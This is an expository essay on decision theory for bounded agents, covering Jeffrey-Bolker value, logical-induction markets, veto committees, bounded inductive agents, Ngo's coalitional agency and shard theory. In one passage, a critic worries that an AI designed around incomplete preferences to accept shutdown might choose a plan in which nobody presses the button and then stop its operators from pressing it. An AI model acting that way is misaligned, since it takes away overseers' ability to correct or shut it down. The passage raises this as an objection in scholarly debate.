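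Demski's alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, whose theory assigns probabilities and values directly to events. An event can be anything the agent can think about, so tables and chairs have the same standing as quarks. A world would be an event that leaves nothing further to specify, but the theory has no worlds because its axioms assume that every event can be divided further.

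The value of an event is, roughly, how welcome the news of it would be. The main requirement is an averaging rule. If A and B can't both happen, then

value of "A or B" = [P(A) × value of A + P(B) × value of B] / [P(A) + P(B)]

If A has probability 0.2 and value 10, and B has probability 0.3 and value 5, then "A or B" has value (2 + 1.5) / 0.5 = 7. Bolker (1998) stated a version without numbers in *The Logic of Decision*, a talk in Jeffrey's honour: if A is better than B, then "A or B" ranks between them.

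Under reductive utility, this rule holds automatically because the values of all three events come from the same underlying worlds. In Demski's version, none of the three values defines the others. The agent can evaluate each event separately, and the rule requires only that the values be consistent with each other.

The agent can use simple arithmetic to update its probability for "I will press the button some day", without inspecting an infinite string. In Demski's example, it starts with a probability of ½ that it will never press the button, ¼ that it will press it on the first day, ⅛ on the second, and so on. Pressing the button on any day is worth 10 and never pressing it is worth −10, so the expected value starts at ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0. If the agent doesn't press the button on the first three days, the probability that it ever will falls to ⅓ after the first day, ⅕ after the second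 and 1/9 after the third, and the expected value falls to about −3.3, −6 and −7.8. Since pressing the button now is worth 10, the agent does so immediately.

### Trading on evaluations that don't fit

Demski prefers a looser version of the theory, based on logical induction. The agent may change its evaluations in any way, as long as they aren't too easy to exploit. A logically uncertain variable replaces the utility function.

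A simple contract shows how exploitation could work. Suppose values run from 0 to 10, and a value contract on an event pays $1 per unit of value if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. The price should be the event's probability times its value, which is $2 for A and $1.50 for B. If the market values "A or B" at 8 instead of 7, that contract costs 0.5 × 8 = $4. A trader can sell it, buy the other two for $3.50 and keep 50 cents. If A happens, the contract on A pays exactly what the trader owes on "A or B", and the same is true of B. If neither happens, nobody owes anything. The trader's profit doesn't depend on how good A or B is, even if nobody ever finds out.

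Garrabrant and colleagues' theorems can apply here, but they require a formula for the variable. One simple way to provide it is to add a new name, u, to the language, with a single axiom placing it between 0 and 1. The formula "x = u" then picks out exactly one number, although no axiom narrows down its value any further. If 10u is the value of whatever actually happens, the contract on A pays 10u dollars if A happens and nothing otherwise. By the theorem about sums, the price of the contract on "A or B" then approaches the combined price of the contracts on A and B, for any efficiently generated sequence of such cases. The averaging rule follows as long as the probabilities of the events don't shrink towards zero.

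On this view, a heuristic about value is a trader that corrects one kind of inconsistency in prices. One trader might apply only the averaging rule. Another, like the earlier rule about double negations, might compare the prices of a single event under two descriptions, such as "half the guests stayed" and "half the guests left". The prices represent the agent's values. The traders only profit from inconsistencies in those prices and don't push the agent towards any outcome, so they aren't value-like components.

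Some faults in valuations appear only over time. Suppose someone values every new gadget at 9 on the day of purchase and at 4 a month later. With each new gadget, a trader can sell a value contract for $9 on the first day and buy it back for $4 a month later, until the first-day price reflects the later drop.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, takes consistency over time as basic and finds that the usual rules for a single moment need further assumptions. Suppose an apple costs $1 today and an orange costs $3, while tomorrow an orange will cost $1 and an apple either $1 or $2. A trader can sell a borrowed orange today and buy three apples. Tomorrow the apples will fetch at least $3 and replacing the orange will cost $1, so the trader gains at least $2. If traders can hold only these two goods overnight, today's price of an apple must be between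 one and two oranges to rule out such profits. Skyrms's condition compares today's prices only with tomorrow's possible prices, so nobody has to say what an apple is really worth.

*Market Logic I* similarly defines a trader's net worth as the value of its holdings at current prices. A trader therefore grows rich by predicting how prices will change, even if no contract ever settles.

The result depends on how the contracts work. *Market Logic II*, Demski's sequel, warns that the financial set-ups behind Dutch book arguments are often "rigged" in favour of their conclusions. It describes another kind of "or", a contract that pays out whichever of two goods has the higher price. This contract doesn't obey the averaging rule, and no trader could profit by trying to make it obey. A choice between outcomes worth 10 and 5 is likewise worth 10 to someone who can pick, whereas the news that one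 of the two will happen may be worth only 7. The averaging rule is right for news, which is what Jeffrey's theory evaluates.

### Why an agent might do without a utility function

The best argument for Demski's view is that it starts from opinions a limited agent could have. People have views about their health, their friends and next week's holiday, and they revise those views by thinking as well as by observing. An agent with a fixed utility function, whose probabilities change only in response to evidence, cannot revise its views by thinking alone. Logical induction was designed to handle such revisions. Demski finds it hard to believe that humans have a utility function, even approximately, but much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

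Evaluations of events can also survive a change in the agent's understanding of the world. Someone who learns that a friend consists of quarks doesn't have to work out again, in terms of quarks, why the friend's happiness matters. The old evaluation remains, and traders can gradually connect it with prices for the new claims about physics. A utility function could also use high-level descriptions from the start, but it would need revising whenever the agent found that those descriptions had left something out.

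A reviewer who posted a critique under Demski's essay agrees that changing pictures of the world are a real problem but finds only a hint of a solution in the essay. The reviewer says a full solution would specify the language in which the agent describes events, explain how observations change the values of those events, and prove theorems that give the agent some guidance. The reviewer also points to infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that addresses the same problem while keeping a utility function but has its own difficulties.

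The review also challenges the button example. Suppose someone picks a random program at the beginning of time, and the button is pressed on day n if the program halts after n steps. Checking any particular day is easy, but the probability that the button is ever pressed equals the probability that a random program halts, a number called Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute. Moving from worlds to events therefore doesn't always make values computable.

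A market can partly cope with this because it needs only a price for today that no efficient trader can exploit, not the exact number, and a program can always compute such prices. The price may still be badly wrong. Demski concedes that if waiting has real benefits, an agent of this kind could put off pressing the button forever while consistently believing that it will eventually press it. Logical induction doesn't guarantee that the agent will recognize an endless delay as endless.

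The reviewer seems right about the burden of proof. The theorems about expected values show that an agent's evaluations will become consistent with one another, but not that an agent acting on them will do well.

### Many consistent sets of values

Even the 50-cent profit on "A or B" shows only that some price has to change. The value of "A or B" could fall from 8 to 7, or the value of B could rise from 5 to about 6.7, which would make the contract on B worth $2 and the contracts on A and B worth $4 together. Either change removes the profit, and arbitrage gives no reason to prefer one.

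Two consistent evaluations can also rank the same options in opposite orders. Subtracting each of the values 10, 5 and 7 from 10 reverses every preference, making A worth 0, B worth 5 and "A or B" worth 3. The new values still satisfy the averaging rule, since (0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 5) / 0.5 = 3.

The same reversal works for an entire logical inductor whose only axiom about u is that it lies between 0 and 1. Replacing u with 1 − u in every sentence, including those on the list of proved sentences, gives a new set of prices. If some trader exploited these prices, a trader that made the same replacement in its orders would have exploited the old ones. The new prices therefore also meet the logical induction criterion, and an agent that follows them seeks the outcomes it previously avoided.

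Even with unlimited time, the price of "u exceeds ½" converges to a limit strictly between $0 and $1, because the axioms never settle the claim. The limit depends on details such as how the designer weights the traders, and those details are not evidence about what is valuable.

Jeffrey's standard for incomplete preferences is similarly permissive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, Jeffrey and most decision theorists after him require only that such preferences be "coherently extendible", meaning that somebody could fill in the gaps without breaking any rule of rationality. A person who has ranked A above B and never thought about C meets this standard, because C could consistently be ranked first, second or last.

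Preferences may not even reveal an agent's probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* points out that they don't determine a single probability function in Bolker's theorem. Suppose one agent gives heads and tails a probability of 50% each and values them at 1 and −1. Another gives heads 75% and tails 25%, and values them at ⅔ and −2. Both value the toss as a whole at zero, so both rank heads above the toss and the toss above tails. In general, multiplying each event's probability by 1 + v/2, where v is its value, and dividing its value by the same factor leaves every ranking unchanged. This holds provided that the agent's overall expected value is zero and every v is above −2.

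A market removes this ambiguity because it prices the claim "heads" separately from the value of heads. If the coin is fair, traders that sell "heads" at 75 cents will make money over a long run of tosses, but no run of tosses would show whether heads is worth 1 or ⅔.

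## The case for traders that hold values of their own

The traders in Demski's market correct inconsistent evaluations, and they would do the same for an agent with the opposite goals. A rival proposal gives the traders goals of their own, which would make them value-like components of the agent. Each trader tries to steer the agent towards an outcome it favours, and the agent's behaviour results from their bids, votes and deals. The agent might then have no single set of values, so defenders of the proposal have to explain how it could still act sensibly.

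### A committee whose members each hold a veto

John Wentworth, who proved that any logical inductor's prices could have come from a market, offered an explanation in 2019. He started from the usual argument for having a utility function, which is that it prevents waste. Suppose someone will pay a cent to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for the original apple. They end up with the same apple and three cents less, and they will make the same trades again. Decision theorists call this a money pump. An agent avoids it if its choices follow a utility function, but Wentworth argued that a committee can avoid it too.

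In his example, the committee chooses a pizza. One member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms, and the committee makes a change only if neither objects. It will swap a plain cheese pizza for one with pepperoni, mushrooms or both. But it won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one.

Every change the committee accepts makes at least one member better off and neither worse off. No series of such changes can lead back to the starting point, so the money pump fails. Yet no utility function over pizzas describes the committee's choices. The function would have to rank the mushroom pizza above, below or equal to the pepperoni pizza. If they were equal, a slightly larger mushroom pizza would be better than the pepperoni one and the committee ought to accept the swap, but the pepperoni lover would still veto it.

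Wentworth shows more generally that if preferences over finitely many options never run in a circle, some committee of this kind has exactly those preferences. Each member corresponds to one dimension of a space, and an option's position along that dimension is its utility for that member. The committee prefers one option to another if the first is higher along some dimension and lower along none. The pizza preferences need two dimensions, and others may need many more.

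A market behaves like such a committee without holding a vote. Each trader can refuse a trade that would leave it worse off, and none of them cares about the others' holdings. Two markets with the same traders and the same prices may respond differently to an offer because their wealth is distributed differently. Neither market will move to the other's distribution on its own, because some trader would lose. This is why economists don't expect a market to have a utility function, even when every trader in it does.

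The same idea explains some preferences that depend on history. Someone might prefer New York to Boston when arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York when arriving from Philadelphia. These preferences are consistent if "New York via Washington" and "New York via Philadelphia" count as different states, just as different distributions of wealth do in a market.

The argument covers only choices without uncertainty, and Wentworth left the version with probabilities as a conjecture. Like the universality theorem, it describes behaviour rather than inner workings. One reader objected that people who talk about subagents usually mean something more substantial than a few missing preferences. Wentworth conjectured in reply that evolution should find minds built as committees easier to improve, because mutations can change the members without producing an animal that wastes resources by going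 in circles. Mutations in most other designs would often produce such an animal.

### Whether the members would give up their vetoes

A committee with vetoes avoids one kind of loss but can suffer another. Suppose it knows it will receive two offers this week. The first would leave the pepperoni lover 3 units better off and the mushroom lover 1 unit worse off, and the second would do the reverse.

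| Plan | Pepperoni lover | Mushroom lover |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | 0 | 0 |
| Accept only the first | +3 | −1 |
| Accept only the second | −1 | +3 |
| Accept both | +2 | +2 |

If each member vetoes the offer that hurts it, the committee refuses both offers, although both members would have been better off accepting both.

In 2023 Wentworth and David Lorell turned against the committee for this kind of reason. According to the summary in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, they argued that agents with missing preferences end up following plans that are worse by their own standards than others they could have followed. The committee's members could prevent this by making deals, such as "I'll allow your swap if you allow mine". The more deals they make, the more the committee acts like an agent with one utility function. For example, an agent that maximised the sum of the two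 members' utilities would also accept both offers.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replies that the loss comes from short-sightedness rather than missing preferences. The vetoing committee considers only the offer in front of it and keeps what it has unless the offer is better. A committee that compared whole plans would rule out refusing both offers, since accepting both is better for everyone. It could then follow any of the other three plans, because switching between them always hurts somebody. It would avoid the loss without deciding how to weigh a gain for one member against harm to the other.

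The paper turns this into a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality, under which an agent looks ahead and never picks a plan that is worse than another available plan. Its proofs show that agents following the rule never knowingly end up with less than they could have had. This holds for agents that reconsider their plans at every step and for agents that anticipate their own future choices, both with and without uncertainty.

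However, once the committee starts carrying out a plan, it behaves as if it had a utility function. If it accepts only the first offer, an observer could describe it as an agent that gives the pepperoni lover more than three times as much weight as the mushroom lover. The paper's answer is the example of a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can predict which it will reach, but it could equally well have gone the other way. Discovering new options later may narrow the agent's choices, but if the options fall into several groups that it can't compare with each other, then under certain assumptions at least one option in each group stays open.

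A critic objected that this only moves the problem to the start. The dispute matters in practice because the philosopher Elliott Thornley had proposed using missing preferences to design an AI that willingly shuts down when someone presses a button. The critic worried that such an AI might begin by picking a plan in which nobody presses the button, and then prevent its operators from pressing it.

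The paper seems right that an agent can avoid sure losses without a utility function. But the critic also has a point, since people who have to deal with the agent care about the plan it is following, even if it could have picked another. The committee can also only choose arbitrarily among the plans that remain open, and it can't learn from experience which member's recommendations work out well.

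### Hypotheses that bid for decisions

A logical inductor learns from experience, but it only sets prices. The obvious way to make it act is to use those prices to calculate each option's expected reward and choose the best. Garrabrant pointed out in 2017 that such an agent never finds out what it would have received from an option it didn't take, so a price that wrongly makes an option look terrible may never be corrected.

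In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) avoid claims about untaken options by not defining what rewards those options would have given. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each round it chooses from a finite list of options, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1.

This also avoids a paradox. Suppose one option always pays ½, and a second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew all the logical facts would know in advance which option it would choose, and that the other one was better. So no agent can know all the logical facts and also choose the best option.

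The agent learns from hypotheses, which take the place of traders. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions. First, it must not overestimate its rewards in the long run. The average

[(estimate₁ − reward₁) + … + (estimate_T − reward_T)] / T

must end up at or below zero, or approach zero, as T grows.

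The other condition concerns hypotheses that promise more than the agent's own estimate. The agent may reject such a hypothesis infinitely often only if it has good evidence against it. To get that evidence, it has to test the hypothesis by following its recommendation in some rounds. The record of a hypothesis is the sum, over these tests, of

reward − promise

In the rounds where the agent rejects the hypothesis, this record must sink towards minus infinity.

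A choice between a sure payment and a remote binary digit of π shows how the conditions work together. The digit pays 1 or 0, and the sure payment alternates between 0.3 and 0.7. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. Its record stays at zero, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times, and from some round on the agent's estimate must be at least the sure payment.

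Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, the tests pay 0.5 on average, and the hypothesis's record doesn't sink. The agent's estimate must therefore eventually be at least 0.49, and similar hypotheses with promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on raise this lower bound to 0.5 in the limit. In the long run the agent must estimate at least 0.5 when the sure payment is 0.3, and at least 0.7 when it is 0.7, so its estimates average at least 0.6.

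Since the agent must not overestimate, it also has to earn an average of 0.6. It would earn only 0.5 by always taking the sure payment or by always betting on the digit. It therefore has to bet on the digit when the payment is low and take the payment when it is high, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its total wealth. The highest bidder pays its bid, decides what the agent does and keeps the reward. For example, a hypothesis with $2 that wins with a bid of $0.70 and earns a reward of $0.50 is left with $1.80. A hypothesis that earns at least as much as it promises doesn't lose wealth, so it can keep winning indefinitely.

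Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance. For example, hypothesis i could get 2^(−i)/n dollars in round n. Over time, each hypothesis's allowance adds up to an unlimited sum, so one that failed early through bad luck can eventually bid again. In a logical inductor, by contrast, a copy of a trader that has used up its budget never returns. The allowances for all hypotheses total only 1/n dollars in round n, which adds up to about $14 over the first million rounds. Since no hypothesis can spend more than it has, the agent's estimates exceed its rewards by at most about 14 in total over those rounds.

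The two conditions lead to guarantees much like those of a logical inductor. If an efficient program can always identify an option that pays at least a certain amount, the agent's long-run average reward will be at least the average of those amounts. In the paradoxical decision, the agent therefore learns to almost always take the option that pays ½. If an option's rewards are too irregular for the agent to predict, the agent learns to earn at least their average. Meeting the two conditions for all hypotheses that run within a given time limit takes longer than that limit, but the excess can grow as slowly as the designer likes.

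Oesterheld and colleagues also let two such agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. In this game, each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. The agents can learn to cooperate almost all the time, because a hypothesis that recommends betrayal is judged by its results in actual tests, where the other agent may also betray. But they can also settle on many other patterns, so cooperation isn't guaranteed.

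As with logical inductors, all this holds only in the long run. The agent also considers only the current round's reward and ignores how its choice affects later rounds. One way to reward preparation is to have agents pay those that acted before them. In *Economy of Minds*, a system of cooperating AI agents, the agents bid for the right to act, and the winner pays the previous agent. An agent that leaves the task in a good state can therefore earn money before anyone finishes the task. According to the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, performance generally fell when the researchers removed parts of the market such as the auction, so dividing up the work was not enough.

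In both systems the reward comes from outside the auction, so the bidders compete to earn it but don't determine what earns it. Such an auction can replace the committee's arbitrary choice among plans, but only after something else has determined what counts as success.

### Ngo's model: betting, bidding, voting and merging

Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI before becoming an independent researcher, has proposed letting the traders determine the agent's values as well. An early sketch, which borrows much from Garrabrant and Demski, describes an agent as a set of traders that take part in a prediction market for beliefs, an auction for actions and an election for values.

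A trader might specialise in one café. It earns money in the prediction market by forecasting what the agent will see, hear and smell there. It can spend some of that money in the auction to control the agent's actions for the next few steps and walk the agent to the café. If this brings a reward, or raises the value the agent expects in the future, the trader earns more. It can also buy votes in the election, which determines which actions earn rewards and which states of the world have value.

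The café trader will probably vote for things like good coffee, because it already uses that concept to make predictions. Traders also pay for their computation, so a separate set of concepts for values would cost them extra. Ngo therefore expects an agent's values to use the same concepts as its most successful predictions and plans. This gives rich traders the most influence over values, which they could use to manipulate the rewards.

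The model can represent inborn drives as subsidized traders. For example, humans seem to have a built-in sensitivity to social status. Ngo would represent it as a fairly simple trader that cares about status and starts with a large sum of money, so it doesn't have to earn its influence by predicting anything.

New traders keep joining, as in logical induction, with a preference for simple ones. But traders that do similar calculations also have a reason to merge, because they can then share the cost of computation. Ngo thinks these mergers turn many small traders into a few broad worldviews with opinions about almost everything. This is in tension with Garrabrant and colleagues' advice to keep the experts small, since a trader with opinions about everything can't easily abstain where it knows little. Ngo admits to having no good account of how merging works.

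In 2025 Ngo published a fuller outline, called coalitional agency. It keeps the market, the auction and the vote, but the reason for them is now that members of a coalition have conflicting interests and may lie. Each institution should therefore be incentive-compatible, meaning that members do best by following the rules honestly.

This also answers the proposal that the members merge their goals into one utility function. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies, under plausible assumptions, that a group of utility maximisers can form a single utility maximiser only by taking a weighted average of their utilities. Ngo applies this to Alice and Bob, who each want as much cake as possible. With weights of 51% and 49%, Alice gets all the cake. With equal weights, the merged agent is indifferent to who gets it, and the smallest bribe could make it give everything to one of them.

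Two people dividing a cake could toss a coin for it, but a utility maximiser can't prefer the coin toss to both of its results, and the loser would have a reason to break the agreement. The rule "I cut, you choose" works much better because neither person has to reveal how much they like cake, and each gets a fair share by looking after their own interests. Ngo concludes that the members of an agent should bargain over procedures like this one instead of trying to agree in advance on what to do in every situation.

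The outline also explains why actions need an auction when beliefs need only a market. A trader that expects a complicated plan to succeed can profit by predicting any part of it, but a trader that wants the plan to succeed has to control every part at once. Ngo adopts the auction of Oesterheld and colleagues for this purpose, because a trader that bids more than the reward it expects will lose money.

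For values, the outline replaces the vague election with a random ballot, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Suppose two traders with half the votes each have to choose a holiday. One values the mountains at 10 and the sea at 0, the other values the sea at 10 and the mountains at 0, and both value a lake at 7. If they vote for their favourites, each has an expected value of 5. If both vote for the lake, each gets 7, so they have a reason to form a coalition. Many such deals would produce coalitions of coalitions, as merging did in the earlier sketch.

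In the example, a trader that breaks the deal while the other votes for the lake can expect 8.5. Under a random ballot, a trader acting alone always does best by voting for its favourite, so the compromise needs some way to make both traders keep the deal. Ngo also acknowledges that traders who can bargain have a reason to start from extreme positions to win larger concessions.

Bargaining of this sort requires fairly sophisticated members. In *Coalitional agency*, another post on the idea, Ngo concedes that assuming an agent's parts understand their own situation is speculative. The argument for the assumption is that internal conflicts in people are hard to describe without it. At the lowest level, Ngo's parts are much simpler, and planning hardly differs from reflex. One part might control the hand for about a second, with a utility of 1 for picking up a cup, 0 for failing and −10 for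 knocking it over.

Ngo accepts that the theory needs much more mathematics before it is more than a hypothesis. Garrabrant and colleagues proved theorems about prices, and Oesterheld and colleagues proved theorems about rewards, but nobody has proved comparable theorems about the market, auction and vote working together. A trader that could both move prices and control actions might profit in ways that neither set of theorems covers.

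### Shards and traders compared

Shards resemble Ngo's traders because both push an agent towards outcomes and compete for influence over its plans, but they are less alike in the details.

| Feature | Trader in a logical inductor | Trader in Ngo's model | Shard |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it is active | When its formulas produce an order | When it bets, bids or votes | In contexts like those in which reward strengthened it |
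| What it submits | Orders for shares in sentences | Bets, bids for control and votes | "Bids" that influence a planner |
| How it gains influence | Profits loosen the limit on its orders | It earns money from predictions and actions | Reward strengthens its circuits |
| What it knows | The price history and its own program | Market prices and its own predictions | A world model shared with other shards |

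Activation by context is the easiest feature of shards to reproduce in a market. A trader that bets only on sums of ones places no orders on other sentences, just as a juice shard does little where there is no juice. But a trader's wealth carries over between contexts. A trader that grows rich in cafés can outbid others in a library, while a shard that dominates in cafés has no obvious advantage in a library.

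*A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* contains one of the few attempts to quantify how values compete within an agent. It describes an agent with two shards, one that values doughnuts and one that values staying thin. Each shard's bidding power depends on the agent's surroundings.

| Context | Doughnut shard | Thinness shard |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut in the room | 10 | 1 |
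| Doughnut in the next room | 5 | 1 |
| Mirror in the room | 1 | 10 |
| Nothing remarkable | 1 | 1 |

It isn't clear how contexts combine. If there is a doughnut in the room, another next door and a mirror on the wall, adding the numbers gives the doughnut shard 16 bids against 12, while multiplying them gives it 50 against 10. A second doughnut in the same room should probably count for less than the first, but nobody knows by how much. The proposal is to train simple agents in a grid of rooms and see which rule best predicts their moves. The model would fail if no consistent rule linked contexts to bids, or if the best rule merely listed what the agent did in every situation.

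LawrenceC also describes shards as bidding by influencing a planner in whatever ways have worked before, rather than by placing orders, offering money or voting directly on actions. If remembering the taste of juice has often led to plans that ended in juice, reward will have strengthened the juice shard's tendency to trigger that memory. But there is no reason to expect the shard to start drawing the planner's attention to a juice carton if it has never done so, however effective that might be. By default, shards do no planning or searching of their own.

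The auction also has a fixed rule for allocating credit. A hypothesis that promises a reward of 0.9 and earns 0.8 loses money, even though 0.8 may be an excellent reward. Shard theory has no such rule, and the credit each shard receives depends on the details of the learning process.

Shard theorists are particularly cautious about treating shards as small agents. When a reader asked why shards aren't full subagents, one proponent guessed that even the most advanced shards won't have private world models to consult. The proponent wanted to avoid suggesting that the mind contains a crowd of little people, but admitted knowing little about how advanced shards would behave.

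Another commenter thought it plausible that shards do have separate world models, and cited a hypothesis by the neuroscientists Michael Shadlen and Daphna Shohamy. On their account, someone choosing between an apple and a chocolate bar retrieves memories of how each tasted and how they felt afterwards. They propose that deciding takes time because these memories are in physically separate networks that have to take turns influencing the decision. A memory that licking juice tastes sweet is a tiny world model that also favours a particular action. If each such network counts as a shard, then shards do have separate world models.

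If the proponent's guess is right, much of Ngo's argument for incentive-compatible procedures doesn't apply to shards. A shard that can't plan won't lie about its preferences or break an agreement when it loses a coin toss. It could still take part in Oesterheld and colleagues' auction, where a hypothesis can be any efficient program. One such program is a simple reflex that always recommends the nearest doughnut and promises a reward of 0.9. If the actual reward is only 0.4, the reflex loses 0.5 each time it wins the auction, and soon it can't afford to outbid the others.

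## Whether anything can settle a bet about value

When two traders disagree about a digit of π, at least one of them is wrong. If someone proves what the digit is, money passes from the loser to the winner. A conflict between values may involve no such mistake. Suppose someone's friend has written a dull novel and asks for an opinion. The person knows that the truth will hurt, that the friend will get over it and that the next book will be better for it, but may still be unable to decide whether honesty matters more than kindness. No further calculation or observation would help them decide.

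Some conflicts rest on factual mistakes. If the person wrongly believes that criticism will make the friend give up writing, a market could correct that belief and the conflict might disappear. The sceptic's point is about any conflict that remains after such corrections. Arbitrage can make the person's evaluations consistent, but many different sets of values would be consistent. An outside reward, like the one in Oesterheld and colleagues' auction, would settle the bets only by assuming an answer to the question being bet on. If the person one day stops feeling torn, nothing shows whether they have learned something about value or their values have simply changed.

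### A trader that bets on its preferences

Suppose an agent goes to a café more often when the market gives a high price to "the coffee there will be good today". One trader is a value-like component that favours the café. Every morning it buys 10 shares at 70 cents, whatever the evidence, to keep the price up. The coffee is good on 60% of days, and the deductive process reports the result each evening. The trader gains $3 on a good day and loses $7 on a bad one, so its average daily result is

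0.6 × $3 − 0.4 × $7 = −$1

A budget of $100 lasts about three months on average. Once the trader has less than the $7 its order puts at risk, Budgeter shrinks the order to fit, and the trader places no orders from the next day on.

This is good for the agent's beliefs, since the trader was spending money to distort a forecast. But the market has also removed the influence of a part of the agent that favoured cafés, for a reason unrelated to whether cafés are worth visiting. The trader could have kept its money by forecasting the coffee accurately, but then its preference would have had no effect on the price.

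The trader might instead buy shares in "a morning in a café is better than a morning in a library". If nobody can ever prove or refute this, the trader never loses a bet, but it never gets its money back either. The claim remains false in some plausible world, and in that world Budgeter counts the whole purchase as a loss. At $7 a day, a budget of $100 covers 14 days and leaves $2 for the fifteenth. The trader therefore has to stop much sooner than it did when it was losing bets, unless it can sell its shares to someone else.

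### Prices of claims that nobody can settle

Statisticians have a principle called Cromwell's rule, which says to keep probabilities of 0 and 1 for logical truths and falsehoods. It takes its name from Oliver Cromwell's plea to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". A logical inductor can break this rule on any particular day, but Garrabrant and colleagues prove that its limiting prices respect a version of it, which they call non-dogmatism:

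- If the axioms do not prove φ, then P∞(φ) < 1.
- If the axioms do not refute φ, then P∞(φ) > 0.

The price of an undecidable sentence therefore converges to a value strictly between $0 and $1. If it converged to $0, the trader described earlier, which keeps buying as the price falls, would exploit the market. A trader that sells as the price rises rules out a limit of $1 in the same way.

One such sentence is "the axioms of Peano arithmetic are consistent", which those axioms cannot prove if they are consistent. Suppose a logical inductor uses these axioms, and let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. The inductor's price on day n for "no proof of a contradiction has f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches $1 as n grows, but its price for the claim that the axioms are consistent converges to a limit below $1.

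Most mathematicians think the general claim is true, so an intermediate price doesn't mean that a question has no answer. It doesn't mean that there is an answer either, because the price of a meaningless new symbol added to the language as a sentence would also settle between $0 and $1. The price of "honesty matters more than kindness" would also settle in that range, whether or not there are moral facts.

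Garrabrant and colleagues also give bounds on the limiting price of an undecidable sentence:

C × 2^(−κ) ≤ P∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C × 2^(−κ)

Here κ is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that writes out φ, and C is a positive constant that is the same for all sentences. If one sentence needs a program ten bits longer than another's, its guaranteed minimum price is about a thousand times lower. This rule would give "only pleasure matters" a higher minimum than a long list of the things people care about, merely because it is shorter. The bounds allow nearly any price between 0 and 1, and they favour neither a claim nor its negation.

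Within that range, the limit depends on the weights given to traders. In the earlier two-trader market, beliefs of 0.9 and 0.3 with equal wealth gave a price of 60 cents. The price is 75 cents if the first trader has $3 and the second $1, and 45 cents if the amounts are reversed. When proofs keep arriving, money moves to the more accurate trader and the starting amounts matter less and less. If no proof ever comes, neither trader can win the other's money, so the starting amounts continue to determine the price. TradingFirm's weights have a similar influence in the full algorithm, and Garrabrant and colleagues chose them to make the sums finite.

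Non-dogmatism has some appeal for claims about value. A non-dogmatic agent would never become completely certain of one principle, and it could later adopt any principle consistent with its axioms, because conditioning on a new axiom produces another logical inductor. But the agent still has to act. With honesty priced at 75 cents, it might tell the friend the truth about the novel, and at 45 cents it might not. The difference would come from a choice of weights that had nothing to do with honesty or kindness.

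### Evidence as the trading of a very rich trader

Perhaps a market doesn't need proofs. In Demski's *Market Logic I*, an outside authority can fix the price of a good forever, much as a proof does. Demski considers this authority unnecessary, because a sufficiently wealthy trader could hold the price there by trading against anyone who moved it. A proof of φ then amounts to a trader that will buy any number of shares of φ for less than $1. On this view, outside evidence is only a convenient way to model an arbitrarily rich trader's influence.

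This does show that a market in values could run without proofs, since traders can profit from changes in price alone. A person's firm moral judgement could also act as a trader, perhaps one that buys shares in "people should keep their promises" whenever the price falls below 80 cents. It would move the price less than a proof would, because it would have limited money and would not push the price all the way to $1.

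But the price then depends on which traders are rich. People are happy to give the deductive process unlimited wealth because they already trust proofs. To give unlimited wealth to a trader with opinions about honesty, they would first have to decide whose opinions to trust, and the market was supposed to settle that.

The market does require a rich trader's opinions to be steady, or at least hard to predict. The deductive process never reverses a verdict, so nobody can profit from its reversals, but others could profit from a rich trader whose opinions changed predictably. If it held the price of the honesty claim at 80 cents on weekdays and 30 cents at weekends, others could buy from it every Sunday, sell to it every Monday and gain 50 cents a share. This requirement doesn't rule out terrible opinions, many of which are steady.

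### A bet that ends in a game

Another approach is to change what a share pays. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, designed a market for claims that no finite set of observations can settle. Some claims need only a simple contract. If "Bob will die" is true, somebody will eventually find out. For "Bob is immortal", the contract can pay $1 at once and require the holder to return it if Bob dies.

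Claims that combine "some" and "every" are harder to settle. "Some number is at least as large as every number" is false. But if a market checked only the numbers up to t on day t, a share in this claim would be worth $1 every day, because t is at least as large as all the numbers checked. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove more generally that once the language allows enough alternations of "some" and "every", no computable rule can give every sentence a value that approaches $1 if the sentence is true and zero if it is false.

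One solution adapts a game devised by the logician Jaakko Hintikka. Someone who holds a share in a "some" claim can exchange it for a share in an example of their choice, while for an "every" claim the opponent chooses the example. The exchanges continue until a computer or an observation can settle the claim. For "every number has a prime above it", the opponent might name 100 and the holder might answer 101. A computer confirms that 101 is prime, and the share pays $1. For "some number is at least as large as every number", the holder might name 1,000, and the opponent wins by naming 1,001.

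Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that every price in this market converges. A claim's price approaches $1 if some program can win the game for the claim against every opposing program, and $0 if some program can always win against the claim. But a claim can be true even if no program can always win for it, and the theorem doesn't determine the limiting prices of such claims.

Some disputes about value could take this form. One example is the claim "for every objection to telling the friend the truth, there is a reply that Anna will accept". The opponent chooses an objection, the holder chooses a reply, and Anna's verdict settles the bet, but only because both sides have agreed to treat it as final. "Honesty matters more than kindness" has no examples to choose from and doesn't lead to anything that a computer or an observer can check. The game can settle a claim through a long argument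 only if the argument ends in something that can be checked outside the game.

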